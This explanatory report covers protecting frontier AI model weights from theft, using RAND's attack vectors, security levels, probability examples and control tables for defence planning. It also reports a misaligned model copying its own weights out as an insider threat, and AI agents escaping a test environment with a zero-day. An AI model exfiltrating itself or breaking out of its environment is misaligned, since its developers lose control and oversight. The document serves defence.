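Attackers usually run unauthorised code by exploiting flaws in software. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. The program's maker had released a fix more than two years earlier. Zero-days, which are flaws with no fix yet, cost more to exploit. RAND cites prices from $10,000 to $2.5 million, so even the cheapest would use up an OC2 operation's whole budget.

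An attacker with two zero-days may get into a server but still set off the monitoring software, while a state that can use 50 at once can probably disable the monitoring too. Chinese law requires people who find such flaws to tell the state before they tell the software's maker. RAND therefore expects the Chinese government to learn of most flaws reported from China before anyone has fixed them.

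Stolen credentials, such as passwords and keys, let an attacker log in as an employee. In 2022 an attacker broke into Uber by using tailored messages to deceive staff and get past the app meant to confirm each login. RAND worries especially about the emergency accounts that some administrators and lawyers hold, because a single account may give access to every encryption key in the company and its owner may know little about security.

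Other attackers target the system that controls access. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued the digital certificates browsers use to check that a website is genuine. They produced false certificates, which exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranians. Such attacks are hard, and this is the only category in which no vector scores 5 even for OC5.

Sometimes an attacker can bypass the main security system because the company has left another way in. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including keys, passwords and backups of employees' computers, through a link that gave access to more than intended. A two-terabyte model would fit in that space 19 times. Configuration mistakes score 3 for OC3, OC4 and OC5, probably because a bigger budget doesn't help an attacker exploit a mistake the company hasn't made. Forgotten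 copies of the weights are different because a training run leaves many behind, and a patient attacker can search for them.

Machine-learning software adds its own weaknesses, partly because developers build it quickly on top of a lot of outside code. In December 2022, attackers slipped a malicious package into prerelease versions of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models, and the package stole sensitive data from the machines that installed it. Attackers could also try to work out the weights from a model's answers, which is called model extraction. Researchers with ordinary customer access have recovered one part of several OpenAI models this way, but nobody has shown that it works for a complete frontier model.

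Attackers can still reach an air-gapped network. RAND cites a survey that found 17 families of malware built to cross air gaps on USB devices over 15 years, all with suspected links to states. One expert told RAND that tests on classified networks had detected unintended communication with the outside about 300 times a year. Side channels are signals that equipment gives off as it works, such as sound, radio waves or changes in power use. Many experts think they carry too little data to leak terabytes of weights, but they could leak the short key that decrypts the weights.

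Attackers can gain physical access with a simple disguise. Some posed as night cleaners at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London and installed devices that recorded what staff typed, in an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. A state can hire local criminals for such work without telling them who is paying, so a failed burglary may not expose the state's involvement.

Attackers can get in through a supplier, even one that has nothing to do with computers. The thieves who stole the data of 110 million customers from Target, an American retailer, first broke into a heating and air-conditioning contractor and then used its access to Target's network. An AI developer also depends on the makers of its chips, office equipment and security software, and attackers who breached any of them could use it to reach the developer.

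Human intelligence and running unauthorised code are the only categories in which every vector scores 5 for OC5. Cuba recruited Ana Montes, an American intelligence employee, through her opposition to US policy in Central America, and she spied for it for well over a decade. A recruiter doesn't have to admit to working for a foreign government. They could pose as a campaigner for openness to an employee who thinks AI companies are too secretive, or claim to want AI slowed down to one who thinks it is moving too fast.

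Attackers can also pressure the company as a whole. An investor might use its stake to push the company into a partnership that gives an outsider legitimate access, without the company realising whom it is serving. In other cases, the company's leaders knowingly provide access, often in secret and for payment.

People can give away ideas more easily than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to the techniques and design knowledge behind AI models and identified 44 attack vectors. The study's participants rated human routes as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. For weights, RAND gave bribery a score of only 1 for OC1 and OC2. One reason may be that an employee can pass on an idea in conversation but has to find a way to copy terabytes of weights.

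### The routes that mainly states can use

RAND says eight attack vectors are probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 (a score of 1) but feasible for OC4 or OC5. It does not list the eight, and nine vectors in its table of scores fit that description.

| Vector | What it involves | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate backdoors | Building a hidden weakness into a security product or standard | 2 | 2 |
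| Model extraction | Working out the weights from a model's answers | 2 | 3 |
| Side channels | Reading signals that equipment gives off | 2 | 3 |
| Defeating physical access controls | Compromising electronic locks, cameras or alarms | 3 | 5 |
| Breaking into secure hardware | Getting secrets out of tamper-resistant devices | 2 | 3 |
| Armed break-in | Sending a trained team that may use violence | 2 | 4 |
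| Military takeover | Seizing the facility by force | 1 | 2 |
| Planted candidates | Training an agent to win a sensitive job | 3 | 5 |
| Leverage over the organisation | Using investment or legal pressure to gain access | 3 | 5 |

These nine vectors affect what a company has to build, because RAND assigns defenses against a vector to the lowest security level whose matching class of attacker scores above 1 on that vector. Protection against side channels therefore begins at SL4, so a company that plans only for criminals and ordinary insiders can leave it out.

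"Infeasible" is too strong a word for an attack with up to a 20% chance of success. Burglars with no known link to a state incapacitated a guard at a Chicago data centre and stole servers, in the fourth break-in there within two years. They seem to have wanted the equipment rather than the data, but anyone who steals a server also takes the data stored on it.

Planting a job candidate may also have become easier. North Koreans working for their government used Claude to get remote jobs under false identities. Their case doesn't contradict the low score for criminals, but an AI model that can help a state agent through a job interview can also help a criminal.

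### Many attempts against one company

A valuable model may attract many operations to steal its weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are ten independent operations, each with a 20% chance of success. The chance that all ten fail is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 89%. If better security cuts each operation's chance of success to 5%, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 40%.

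If each operation independently has a chance *p* of stealing the weights, the chance that at least one of *n* operations succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance passes 50% with the fourth operation if *p* is 20%, and with the fourteenth if *p* is 5%.

A 5% chance of success and a 20% chance both score 1 on RAND's scale. To keep the chance that at least one of ten operations succeeds below 10%, the developer would have to reduce the chance for each to about 1%, and a score of 1 doesn't show whether it has done so. Ten operations is a plausible number, since RAND believes that the leading states can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, although they spread these over many targets.

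If all ten operations relied on the same software flaw, they would succeed or fail together, and the total would stay close to 20%.

### Chains of steps that must all succeed

A theft usually takes several steps, and the attacker must complete all of them. In the hypothetical example below, the attacker has to log in as an employee, reach the servers that hold the weights, decrypt the files and copy them out before anyone intervenes. The probability given for each step assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

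| Step | Separate defences | Copying out made harder | One administrator account controls the last two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in as an employee | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Reach the weight servers | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Decrypt the files | 70% | 70% | 100% |
| Copy them out | 50% | 10% | 100% |
| **Whole theft** | **17%** | **3%** | **48%** |

Multiplying the four chances in the first column gives about 17%. Cutting any one of them to a fifth of its value, such as the last step from 50% to 10%, divides the result by five. The developer can therefore concentrate on the step cheapest to harden, as long as the attacker can't bypass it.

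The last column shows the effect of a shared weakness. On reaching the servers, the attacker captures an administrator's account that also controls the decryption keys and the limit on outgoing data, so the last two steps succeed automatically. The true risk is 48%, because the attacker can switch off the limit that seemed to reduce it to 3%. Multiplying the separate figures would therefore underestimate the risk fourteenfold.

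Shared weaknesses make it less likely that at least one of many attempts succeeds, because the attempts tend to fail together. But the defences also tend to fail together, so an attacker is more likely to get through every step in a chain.

An attacker may also have more than one way to complete a step. If deceiving an employee works 80% of the time, bribing one works 60% of the time, and the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 92%. A company that stopped deception entirely would still face a 60% chance that bribery works.

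Multiplying RAND's own scores in such a chain would count some difficulties twice, because each score already reflects whether the attacker could carry out any earlier attacks that the vector requires.

### Why the scores may be wrong

RAND gives several reasons to think that its scores are too low. Some state attacks never become public, and those that do have often gone unnoticed for years. States may also have methods that nobody else has thought of. For example, academics published differential cryptanalysis, a technique that could undermine most ciphers of the time, in the late 1980s, but IBM had discovered it by 1974, and the US National Security Agency already knew of it then.

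Estimates based on cost may not account for how cheaply states can reuse their tools, although each use increases the risk of discovery. RAND also assumes that the state is attacking a company in another country, so its scores understate the risk to a company whose own government is prepared to spy on it or raid its offices.

The scores could also overstate an attacker's chances, because they describe the most capable attacker in each class and a victim with only basic security. An ordinary criminal group attacking a leading AI company would do worse than its class's scores suggest.

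The scores for weak attackers are probably out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) returned to a set of exercises in breaking into deliberately vulnerable systems. In an earlier study, novices and technically skilled people almost never solved the harder exercises, even with eight hours and chatbots based on the leading models of August 2025. The researchers then gave the same exercises to Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, with instructions that required no knowledge of hacking. It solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20.

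An OC1 attacker could easily afford that. In 2024, RAND gave this class a 3 for exploiting flaws that already have a patch and a 1 for zero-days. Sperisen and colleagues now think it reasonable to assume that novices can break into many unpatched systems, or will be able to very soon. Nobody defended the systems in their exercises, so the results are weaker evidence about a company that watches its network closely. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 did use a zero-day, but a leading developer had built them, not an amateur.

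RAND marked seven vectors as liable to change very quickly: deceiving staff, guessing passwords and the five AI-specific attacks. It did not mark the exploitation of software flaws, where AI has since made a large difference. Defenders have the same AI tools, but Nevo, the lead author of the 2024 RAND study, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that they tend to adopt them more slowly because they have to evaluate and approve them first.

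The experts disagreed most about attacks outside ordinary hacking. According to RAND, their views varied little on software flaws, stolen credentials, and attacks that break or bypass access controls. Their views varied widely on physical entry, attacks through suppliers, human intelligence operations and unusual access to networks, and especially on side channels and large stocks of zero-days. Most experts agreed that there was large uncertainty about AI-specific attacks, and their assessments of model extraction ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible.

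RAND's table gives one number per class and no range, so a score of 3 may reflect general agreement or a split between experts who would have said 1 and others who would have said 5. The scores are therefore least certain for the routes that matter most against states. The experts agreed more about insiders, whom they generally regarded as a significant risk that deserves significant effort. Insiders can help with attacks in many of the nine categories.

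## Why the same defences hinder several adversaries

A company can't know in advance who will try to steal its weights, and even RAND's experts disagreed about what states can do. Most defences don't depend on the answer. A cap on outgoing data, for example, slows down a foreign intelligence officer, a ransomware gang and a disgruntled engineer alike. The case for relying on general defences of this kind has four parts:

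1. Most controls block a route to the weights, whoever takes it.
2. Different attackers share many routes, and every thief has to get the data out.
3. Stronger attackers also use the methods of weaker ones.
4. A thief may sell, leak or lose the weights, so preventing one theft also denies them to later holders.

RAND provides most of the evidence that different adversaries use the same attack routes. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in *Situational Awareness* in 2024 that weak security would hand advanced AI to the Chinese Communist Party, and that a terrorist or rogue state could also steal the model and bypass every safety measure. Nevo wants a national programme to make it possible to defend against the most capable states, and expects it to protect against "the overwhelming majority of threat actors" too. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed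 with securing LLM model weights*, Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's security chief, said the company worried much more about the technology spreading to the wrong people than about losing intellectual property.

### Shared routes and a shared exit

A login system that requires a hardware key as well as a password shuts out anyone without the key, whether they work for a government or a gang. RAND's examples include very different attackers who used deceptive messages. Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, got into Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung with tailored deceptive messages and similar tricks. In Operation Aurora, which Google traced to China, attackers used deceptive messages to steal trade secrets from Google and other leading American companies.

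RAND cites a finding by Google's cloud division that state hackers consistently exploit weak passwords, which account for nearly half of the security incidents on its customers' accounts. Anyone can buy a $180 USB cable that gives them remote control of the device it is plugged into, so banning unknown cables helps against almost any attacker who can get near a desk.

Of RAND's 38 attack vectors, 29 score above 1 both for criminals and insiders (OC3) and for the most capable states (OC5), so roughly three-quarters of the list is relevant to both classes. But a control on a shared route can work much better against one attacker than another. Installing software updates promptly, for example, stops a gang that relies on published flaws but does little against a state with 50 zero-days.

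An outsider who steals an employee's password or laptop gets only that employee's access. RAND says that at SL3, reducing the risk from insiders also reduces the risk from attackers who pose as them. It tells companies aiming for SL3 to assume that attackers have unexpected access or abilities. The attackers might be insiders, have zero-days, or have studied the system for longer than the people who built it. An extra barrier around the weights helps in all three cases, so the company doesn't need to know which one it faces.

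Monitoring also hinders more than one kind of adversary. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a team that continuously checks who can reach each part of the model's infrastructure and how they use that access. An attempt to read every weight file at once should look odd to such a team, whether it comes from the account's owner or from someone who stole the account.

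Every thief also has to get the files out, so defending the point where data leaves helps however the attacker got in. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for resisting the most capable states, calls for a physical limit on outgoing data that prevents theft "even if other security measures fail". RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

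Limiting outbound network traffic doesn't stop some attackers. A saboteur can damage the weights where they are stored, an employee can misuse the model on the company's own machines, and a thief can carry the weights out of the building on a drive.

Stronger attackers also use simple methods, so any defence against states includes the defences against criminals. RAND builds its security levels this way, so a system at SL5 also has every control from SL1 to SL4. Closing the easy routes forces a state to use a rare zero-day or risk an agent, and each use of either makes its discovery more likely. Protection that stops a state should also stop most criminals, but the reverse may not be true.

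### Where stolen copies go

*AI and Cheap Weapons*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that once someone has stolen, sold or published a model, its offensive abilities are available to anyone who can get a copy. No theft of a closed frontier model has been confirmed, so the nearest evidence comes from hacking tools, which states also try to keep to themselves.

One such tool is Coruna, an iPhone hacking kit containing 23 exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws). Google tracked it through three sets of users in 2025. A surveillance company's customer used it against carefully chosen targets, then a suspected Russian espionage group used it against Ukrainians, and then a criminal group operating from China used it in broad campaigns. Google doesn't know how the kit changed hands, but suspects an active market.

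The security company iVerify called Coruna one of the most significant cases it had seen of such tools spreading from surveillance vendors to states and then to large-scale crime, according to The Hacker News' *Coruna iOS Exploit Kit Uses 23 Exploits* (2026). iVerify also thought the kit resembled earlier tools from groups affiliated with the US government.

Since at least November 2025, several surveillance vendors and suspected state groups have also used another set of iPhone exploits, DarkSword, against targets in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. Google found that the suspected Russian group that had used Coruna against Ukrainian targets had adopted DarkSword too.

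States also lose secrets to one another. According to RAND, Chinese state hackers have several times got hold of software flaws that the US National Security Agency was keeping for its own use. They were using one, EpMe, at least four years before anyone discovered it. The Vault 7 leak exposed the CIA's hacking capabilities in 2017.

Weights would probably spread less easily than exploits. To use an exploit, an attacker has to send it to the victim's device, where a defender or a rival can capture it. Google obtained the complete Coruna kit after the criminals began using it widely. A stolen model can stay on the thief's servers, and the victims of attacks it helps to plan never receive a copy. Weight files are also far larger than exploits. But stolen weights have more time to leak, because they keep working, whereas a software update can make an exploit useless.

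A state might also pass the weights on. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee thinks states are unlikely to publish them, because public knowledge of the theft would harm their diplomatic relations. The post is short, and Banerjee calls it hastily written. The developer could also test a public copy to see whether the model was its own. A private sale is easier to hide, and Banerjee suggests another country might pay more than $100 million. But Banerjee doubts the weights would be worth much if freely available models were only a couple of months behind.

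A leading state therefore seems more likely to lose a stolen model by accident, or to have it stolen again, than to spread it deliberately. A spy agency that steals a model creates another copy for others to steal, perhaps with weaker security than the developer's. A less powerful state that needs money has more reason to sell its copy.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals have a 3% chance each year of stealing the weights themselves. A state has a 10% chance, and if it succeeds, there is a 30% chance that its copy later reaches the criminals. The criminals' chance of getting a copy from that year's thefts is then 5.9%, and about half of that risk comes through the state. Preventing the state's theft would reduce their chance to 3%, even if the company did nothing more about criminals. If the state's copy never leaked, preventing its theft would not change the criminals' chance.

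Weights can also pass from a weaker thief to a stronger one. An intelligence service that failed to break into the company might buy the weights from a gang that succeeded.

### Eleven controls and six adversaries

The table covers nine general controls and two that target particular countries. No one has measured the effects of these controls, so the ratings are rough judgements based on RAND's scores and lists of controls. They assume the company has put each control in place competently.

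| Control | Leading state | Lesser state | Criminals | Insider | Terrorist group | The model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few people with access and few copies | Partial: can spend years on the people who remain | Strong: has fewer staff to bribe or deceive | Strong: finds no forgotten copies | Strong: most staff have nothing to take | Strong: a sympathiser on the staff seldom has access | Partial: fewer systems lead to the weights |
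| Interface that prevents copying | Partial: may have a zero-day for it | Strong: a stolen login doesn't yield the files | Strong: deceiving one employee isn't enough | Strong: ordinary work doesn't expose the files | Strong: defeating it takes rare skills | Partial: most tasks don't require access to the files |
| Approval by two people | Partial: can recruit or threaten both | Strong: needs a second recruit | Strong: needs a second bribe | Strong: needs an accomplice | Strong: needs a second sympathiser | Partial: people have to agree to sensitive steps |
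| Cap on outgoing data | Partial: can recruit someone to carry out a drive | Strong: slow copying gives staff time to notice | Strong: delays a group that wants money soon | Partial: doesn't affect a drive in a bag | Strong: staying hidden for long takes skill | Strong: applies to any sender |
| Prompt software updates | Weak: has a stock of zero-days | Partial: can buy a few zero-days | Strong: published flaws are a cheap way in | Weak: already has a login | Strong: seldom has zero-days | Partial: OpenAI's agents used a zero-day in July 2026 |
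| Confidential computing | Partial: may be able to break the hardware | Strong: controlling the server doesn't reveal the weights | Strong: an administrator's account gives them less | Partial: restricts administrators but not approved readers | Strong: attacking secure chips takes specialists | Partial: shields the weights from other software |
| Guards and device searches | Partial: can defeat locks and cameras | Strong: deters the burglars it might hire | Strong: adds a risk of arrest | Partial: may find a drive at the exit | Partial: a well-armed group could force its way in | Weak: a model acts through software |
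| Vetting of staff | Partial: can train an agent with a clean record | Partial: catches careless false identities | Partial: reveals some criminal ties | Partial: motives can change after hiring | Partial: reveals some extremist ties | Weak: covers only people |
| Supplier checks | Partial: can corrupt a trusted supplier | Partial: loses the easier suppliers | Strong: often rely on a weak supplier | Weak: is already inside | Weak: seldom uses this route | Partial: can keep out data that would corrupt the model |
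| Blocking one country's internet addresses | Weak: can connect from elsewhere | Weak: may not be the country on the list | Weak: operate from many countries | Weak: connects from the office | Weak: can connect from elsewhere | Weak: already runs inside |
| Rejecting job applicants of one nationality | Partial: can recruit other people | Weak: may not be the country on the list | Weak: can bribe anyone | Weak: anyone can have a grievance | Weak: draws members from many countries | Weak: covers only people |

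Eight of the nine general controls are strong against criminals, but none of them is strong against a leading state. RAND therefore asks for more independent layers of defence at higher security levels: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Four controls that each halved a state's chance of success would together cut it to a sixteenth of its original value, provided they shared no weak point.

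### Controls aimed at one adversary

Blocking a country's internet addresses is easy and gets rid of some nuisance traffic, so a company may as well do it. It does little to stop a serious attacker, who can connect through a machine in another country. Screening staff by nationality has a much bigger downside, because the company loses talented people, and it would have missed Williams, the Australian in the Operation Zero case.

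Thiergart and colleagues propose vetting people according to what they can access. Their draft has five levels of sensitivity. Staff at the lowest level undergo basic checks, while those at the top two levels are also interviewed, along with their references. Monitoring and restrictions after employment also increase with access. An employee recruited by China, one bribed by a gang and one who wants to publish the weights all face the same checks if they do the same job.

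Some controls hinder only one kind of attacker because no other kind uses the route they block. Shielding that stops equipment from leaking signals is expensive and mainly hinders states. Vetting investors, which RAND includes at SL4, also mainly hinders states.

Knowledge of a particular adversary is also valuable. At SL4, RAND wants security staff with experience of dealing with intelligence agencies, since states have abilities that other attackers lack. In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Gupta reports that Brianna Rosen, the former White House official, argued that AI companies need the government's classified threat assessments. Such information can also improve defences against other adversaries. If a company learns that a Chinese group is exploiting a certain type of router, it can replace the router and close that route to all attackers.

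Rosen also recommends that companies isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control over suppliers and limit employees' access. She had China in mind, but each of these measures would hinder some of the other adversaries in the table.

### Four thieves and two controls

An invented example shows how a company might compare a general control with a targeted one. Four actors each have an independent chance of stealing the weights in a given year. The company can afford only one of two controls. The first halves all four actors' chances, while the second reduces only the leading state's chance, from 10% to 2%.

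| Actor | No new control | General control | Targeted control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading state | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| Lesser state | 5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Criminals | 3% | 1.5% | 3% |
| Insider | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| **At least one theft** | **18.7%** | **9.7%** | **11.5%** |

Without a new control, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98), or 18.7%. The general control leaves a lower total risk than the targeted one. But an official who counts only the leading state prefers the targeted control, because it leaves a 2% risk of theft by that state, compared with 5% under the general control.

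Even a control that stopped the leading state completely would leave a total risk of 9.7%, no better than the general control, because the other three actors together pose about as much risk as the state does.

This result depends heavily on assuming that the general control works equally well against everyone, and the table of controls suggests that it usually won't. If the general control halved the three smaller risks but cut the state's chance only from 10% to 9%, the total would be 13.5%, and the targeted control would be better. The general control has to bring the state's chance below about 6.9% to be the better choice.

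Shared routes also weaken the assumption that the actors succeed or fail independently. Suppose all four actors depend on the same weaknesses, so that whenever one succeeds, every actor with a higher chance succeeds too. The total risk then equals the highest of the four chances, which is 10% before any new control. Either control would reduce it to 5%, so the company would have no reason to prefer the general one.

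The harm from each theft matters too. An actor's expected harm is its chance of stealing the weights multiplied by the harm its theft would do. If thefts by the three smaller actors would be equally harmful, the targeted control prevents more expected harm when a theft by the leading state would be at least 1.7 times as bad as one of theirs. Many people would put this ratio much higher for a model that helps with espionage or weapons.

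The total risk of theft is a better guide when stolen copies spread. If any stolen copy would soon reach all four actors, it would hardly matter who stole it, and the company should minimise the chance of any theft. If each thief kept its copy to itself, the company should give most weight to the thief that could do the most harm. A general control is therefore the better choice only if it substantially reduces the risk of theft by the state, or if the other thieves would do comparable harm, perhaps by passing on their copies. The company could also buy both controls, which would reduce the total risk to 5.9% if their effects multiplied.

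### The model as an insider

A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, might try to copy its own weights somewhere outside their control. Banerjee includes the model in a list of possible thieves. The model resembles an insider because the company gives it legitimate access to internal systems so it can do useful work.

Thiergart and colleagues call misaligned or compromised models "a distinct form of insider threat" that could sabotage research or steal weights. They say that defences against this threat "substantially overlap" with defences against states. Their first draft, from March 2026, contains no measures specifically for misaligned AI, though they expect later versions to address it more directly.

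Some defences against human attackers plausibly also hinder an AI model acting as an adversary. A limit on outgoing data applies whether a person or a model sends it, and a rule that two people must approve a sensitive action applies however the request arose. But measures that depend on a person's background or physical presence do nothing against a model. This overlap is a judgement based on the design of the defences, and a company would have to test its own controls against its own models before relying on it.

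The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows why such tests are worthwhile. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked research on AI systems that attack their own host infrastructure fifth among the field's most cost-effective priorities.

### Where the overlap fails

Even attackers in the same class can require different defences. RAND puts insiders, criminal hackers and terrorists in OC3 because robust protection against each of them takes similar investment, but it describes the measures required as "partially but not fully overlapping". SL3 therefore includes every measure needed against any of these groups. SL2 does not cover insiders, and RAND names them as one of the biggest remaining risks at that level.

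The gap between criminals and leading states is wider. According to Gupta, the reviews behind the Financial Times report suggested that OpenAI's and Anthropic's defences could deter criminals but might not stop a state such as China.

Some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker. Others claimed no system could be much of an obstacle to a top-priority operation by a leading state. If the first group is right, general controls provide nearly all the protection a company needs, and it can stop at SL3. If the second is right, even SL5 protects only against weaker attackers, which may still be worth the money. RAND's own position is between the two, since it expects SL5 to stop most top-priority operations by leading states but says nobody can achieve it yet.

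A developer's own government can get the weights without a break-in by legally demanding access, and the employees who comply are using their access as the company told them to. Two-person approval doesn't prevent this if the company orders both people to agree. Stronger defences against foreign governments may increase this danger by involving the developer's own government more closely. RAND expects a company to need help from the national-security community to reach SL5, and Thiergart and colleagues think that vetting staff well enough may require government involvement.

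Nevo proposes that the government own the most secure data centres and run them with private partners. That would make the weights much harder for a foreign state to steal, but it would also put them in a facility owned by the developer's own government. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) considers a secure national project to build AI far beyond human ability, and argues that it would concentrate power in unprecedented ways and need robust oversight to prevent misuse. Defences against foreign spies don't provide that oversight.

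Attackers can also move to an easier target. Suppose two companies have equally useful models and each has a 10% chance of losing its weights if a gang attacks it. If one company halves its risk, the gang can attack the other, and the chance that the gang gets a model stays at 10%. The improvement protects the first company without making the public safer. Criminals can switch targets easily, but an insider usually has access to only one company, and a state may want a particular model.

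Security varies widely between companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers have committed to protecting their weights against criminal groups and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. Nevo argues that a company that invests heavily in security is at a disadvantage if its competitors don't. Common minimum standards would reduce both the variation between companies and this disadvantage.

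A thief can change methods as well as targets. RAND warns that spending more on one category of attack doesn't make up for a gap in another, so a company with excellent network security can still lose its weights to a bribed technician. Other thieves may turn to distillation, which weight security doesn't prevent. American agencies accuse six China-based companies of distillation attacks, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

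Secrecy also conflicts with outside oversight. RAND's measures for SL4 include treating details of the weight security system as sensitive, because an attacker who knows the design can look for its weak points. But this makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the design is any good, or whether the developer is misusing its own model. Outside audits carry a risk too, since RAND notes that auditors may have privileged access to internal networks, and an attacker could take over that access.

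Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called in December 2026 for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems, Daily Sabah reports. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) goes further, suggesting that countries could monitor AI use by confining the weights to a few data centres, with security strong enough for another party to verify that insiders can't get them out. Under an international agreement, that party could be a rival government, and its inspectors could be spies. The developer would have to let them test the controls without letting them copy the weights, which calls for the same restricted interfaces it should already use for its own staff.

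## The controls to build first, and how to limit the rate at which data leaves

A developer that can't afford every defence at once should start with the ones closest to the weights. In 2024 RAND picked out seven measures for developers to put first:

- gathering all copies into a few monitored systems
- letting fewer people reach them
- hardening the interfaces that people use
- running an insider programme
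- building more than one layer of defence
- hiring outsiders to attack the result
- adopting confidential computing

According to RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, a company could complete all seven of its priority measures within a year, but none was in wide use when it was published. Six of them are among its requirements for security level 3 (SL3) or below. The seventh, confidential computing, comes at SL4, partly because the versions built into AI chips in 2024 did not resist physical attack.

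### The five security levels

| Level | What it should withstand | What it mainly adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1) | Commercial security products, modern devices, encrypted weights |
| SL2 | Most professional opportunistic efforts (OC2) | Standard good practice without gaps, and no weights on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Far fewer ways to reach the weights |
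| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading institutions (OC4) | Isolated storage, with critical limits built into hardware |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | Near-total isolation, which nobody can yet combine with a public service |

For each security level, RAND provides a benchmark, which lists the measures it estimates a system needs at minimum. RAND does not offer the benchmark as a certification, and a company could leave out one measure and reach the same result another way. The experts largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2. They disagreed on details of the SL3 benchmark, with some wanting slightly more and others slightly less.

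RAND advises companies to finish one level before spending heavily on the next, because costs rise steeply. But it advises a company that has to climb several levels within a few years to start the slowest jobs early.

Basic controls come first because all the others depend on them. Many of RAND's experts independently raised the importance of modern, well-built infrastructure, and the others agreed. The requirements tighten with each security level (SL), as the deadlines for software updates show. At SL1, company devices must install updates within two weeks. Personal devices must install security updates within seven days at SL2, and critical ones within two days at SL3.

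### Find every copy

The first step is to inventory every snapshot, test version and backup of the weights, because a company can't protect copies it has forgotten. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group working towards SL5, mentioned that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. RAND rules this out at SL2, so a developer that allows it has not fully met that level.

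At SL2, researchers may copy weights between internal servers, as long as the company either blocks copies that break its rules or regularly searches for them. At SL3, researchers may not make these copies, and the company keeps the weights in a few central locations, on machines that aren't used for less secure work. When the company needs another full copy, perhaps for a new data centre, several people must approve it, including a senior executive such as the head of security.

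Tracking every copy of the weights and keeping them only on well-defended servers prevents the easiest theft, in which an intruder takes an old snapshot from a neglected server. It also makes the later measures possible, since a rule about who may open the weights is of little use if nobody knows where they are. The control is inconvenient for researchers, who have to wait for space on a shared system instead of copying a model to a spare machine and starting work.

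Inventories tend to fail by going out of date, since a training run keeps producing new snapshots. A search for known file names will also miss renamed or compressed copies. Searching for any very large file catches some of these.

RAND also suggests leaving a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee uses, so that anyone who opens it sets off an alarm. Many of its experts thought such traps don't work.

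### Cut the number of people with access

For SL3, RAND limits how many people have access to the weights according to what they can do with them. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a system that restricts output, up to 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may copy them. All access is temporary, and outside services are not given access.

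These numbers were among the most disputed in the study. Some experts insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the total fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

Invented figures illustrate how much it helps to give fewer people access. If each person with access has a 0.1% chance per year of giving a thief a way in, through bribery, threats or carelessness, the yearly chance that at least one does is 63% with 1,000 people, about 10% with 100, and about 2% with 20. The improvement would be smaller against a state, which could concentrate on the remaining 20 people.

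Thiergart warns that the extreme separation of information typical of American government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. This is a strong objection to hiding research ideas from colleagues, but a weaker one to restricting access to the weight files, because most researchers need to use a model and few need a copy of its files.

The official list of people with access is usually incomplete. An engineer gets access for an urgent repair and keeps it. An administrator who isn't on the list can reset the password of someone who is. The company therefore has to count everyone who could give themselves access, and make permissions expire unless somebody renews them.

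### Let people use the weights without copying them

At SL3 even authorised staff can't simply open the weight files. RAND offers three ways for them to work instead.

The first control is a set of functions that the security team has checked and approved. The public service needs only one, which takes in text and returns text. Researchers who adjust a model need two more, one to pass data forwards through the model and one to pass corrections back, and neither shows them the weights. The team has to check each function thoroughly, because even one that looks harmless can leak the weights. For instance, if a function returns a single weight, anyone who calls it enough times can copy the whole model.

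The second way lets researchers run any code on a server that limits how much data can leave. RAND's example is 400 kilobytes an hour, which is more text than a person can read in that time but only about 3.5 gigabytes a year. The third way is the isolated network, for work that needs full access.

RAND also suggests a personal quota of one gigabyte a month, for at most 50 accounts. A thief with one account would need more than 40 years to take a trillion-weight model stored in 500 gigabytes, but a thief who controlled all 50 would need ten months. Personal quotas therefore need a shared limit as well, which RAND suggests setting below 1% of the model's size per year. For this model, that is under five gigabytes a year, so RAND's two example limits can't both apply to it.

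This measure probably burdens researchers more than any other in SL3. RAND notes that popular software for finding faults in models and studying how they work gives its users the full weights. The company has to rebuild those tools or move the work that depends on them to the isolated network.

A team under deadline pressure may keep an old tool that reads the weight files directly, and a thief who finds it can bypass the new interface. The developer gets the interface's full benefit only after removing all direct access to the files.

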